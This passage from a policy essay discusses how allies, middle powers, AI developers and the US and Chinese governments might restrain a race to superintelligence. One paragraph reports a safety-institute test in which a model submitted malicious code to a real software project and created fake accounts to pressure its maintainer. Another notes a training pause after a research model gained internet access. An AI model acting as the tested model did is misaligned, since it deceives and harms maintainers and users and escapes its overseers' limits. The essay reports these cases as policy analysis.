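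Middle powers could also form their own coalition to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. This would suit states that fear being at the mercy of whichever superpower wins. But Washington could undermine the coalition by offering deals to its members or threatening them one at a time. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but members would accept them only if they already took the danger very seriously.

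Forethought's advice to help the United States win is easier for allies to follow, because it asks them to work with their patron. It may get them a better share of the results, but they would use up their leverage on securing a good place in the race instead of making the race safer.

### Testing by an ally

Britain has more modest influence through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests American models. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted and published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

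An ally found a serious fault in a leading American model and made it public, whereas Attlee could only ask Truman what he intended. But AISI relies on the companies for access, which Anthropic reportedly did not give it before launching Mythos 5.1. Testing therefore gives Britain knowledge and some public influence, but no power to stop a project. A more secure arrangement would make testing by allies a condition of release, perhaps in return for the chip equipment they supply.

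### The developers' pauses

So far the companies have restrained themselves more visibly than any ally has. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

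On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop without waiting for its rivals. No team in the games did so at the final stage. But the companies paused training or evaluation for weeks, while the players had a finished technology and a chance to win. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company also sets the terms of its own pause and can end it at any time. The American government could require such pauses, but would be reluctant to without some assurance about China.

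### What Trump and Xi have agreed

In 2026 the United States and China held their first official talks on AI since Trump returned to office, but their positions were far apart at the start. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that each government saw the other as the problem. On 24 September, the day the two sides met in Washington, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). President Trump said of the subject, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

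Trump and Xi still agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed both in nearly the same words, except that it wrote "AI" where the US government now writes "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit also sped up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

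Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

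Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. This rivalry need not rule out cooperation, since the superpowers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War. But that treaty mostly restrained other states, and the superpowers kept their own arsenals. An AI agreement that dealt with the main danger would have to slow the two leading countries, and neither has offered to slow down.

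Neither government has publicly promised to restrain its partners' AI projects, either. That may be the easier promise to get, because the leaders would give up little and it would protect both from the same accidents. The incident channel could be a start if each government used it to warn the other about a dangerous project in the other's bloc, as Moscow warned Washington about South Africa's test site in 1977. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
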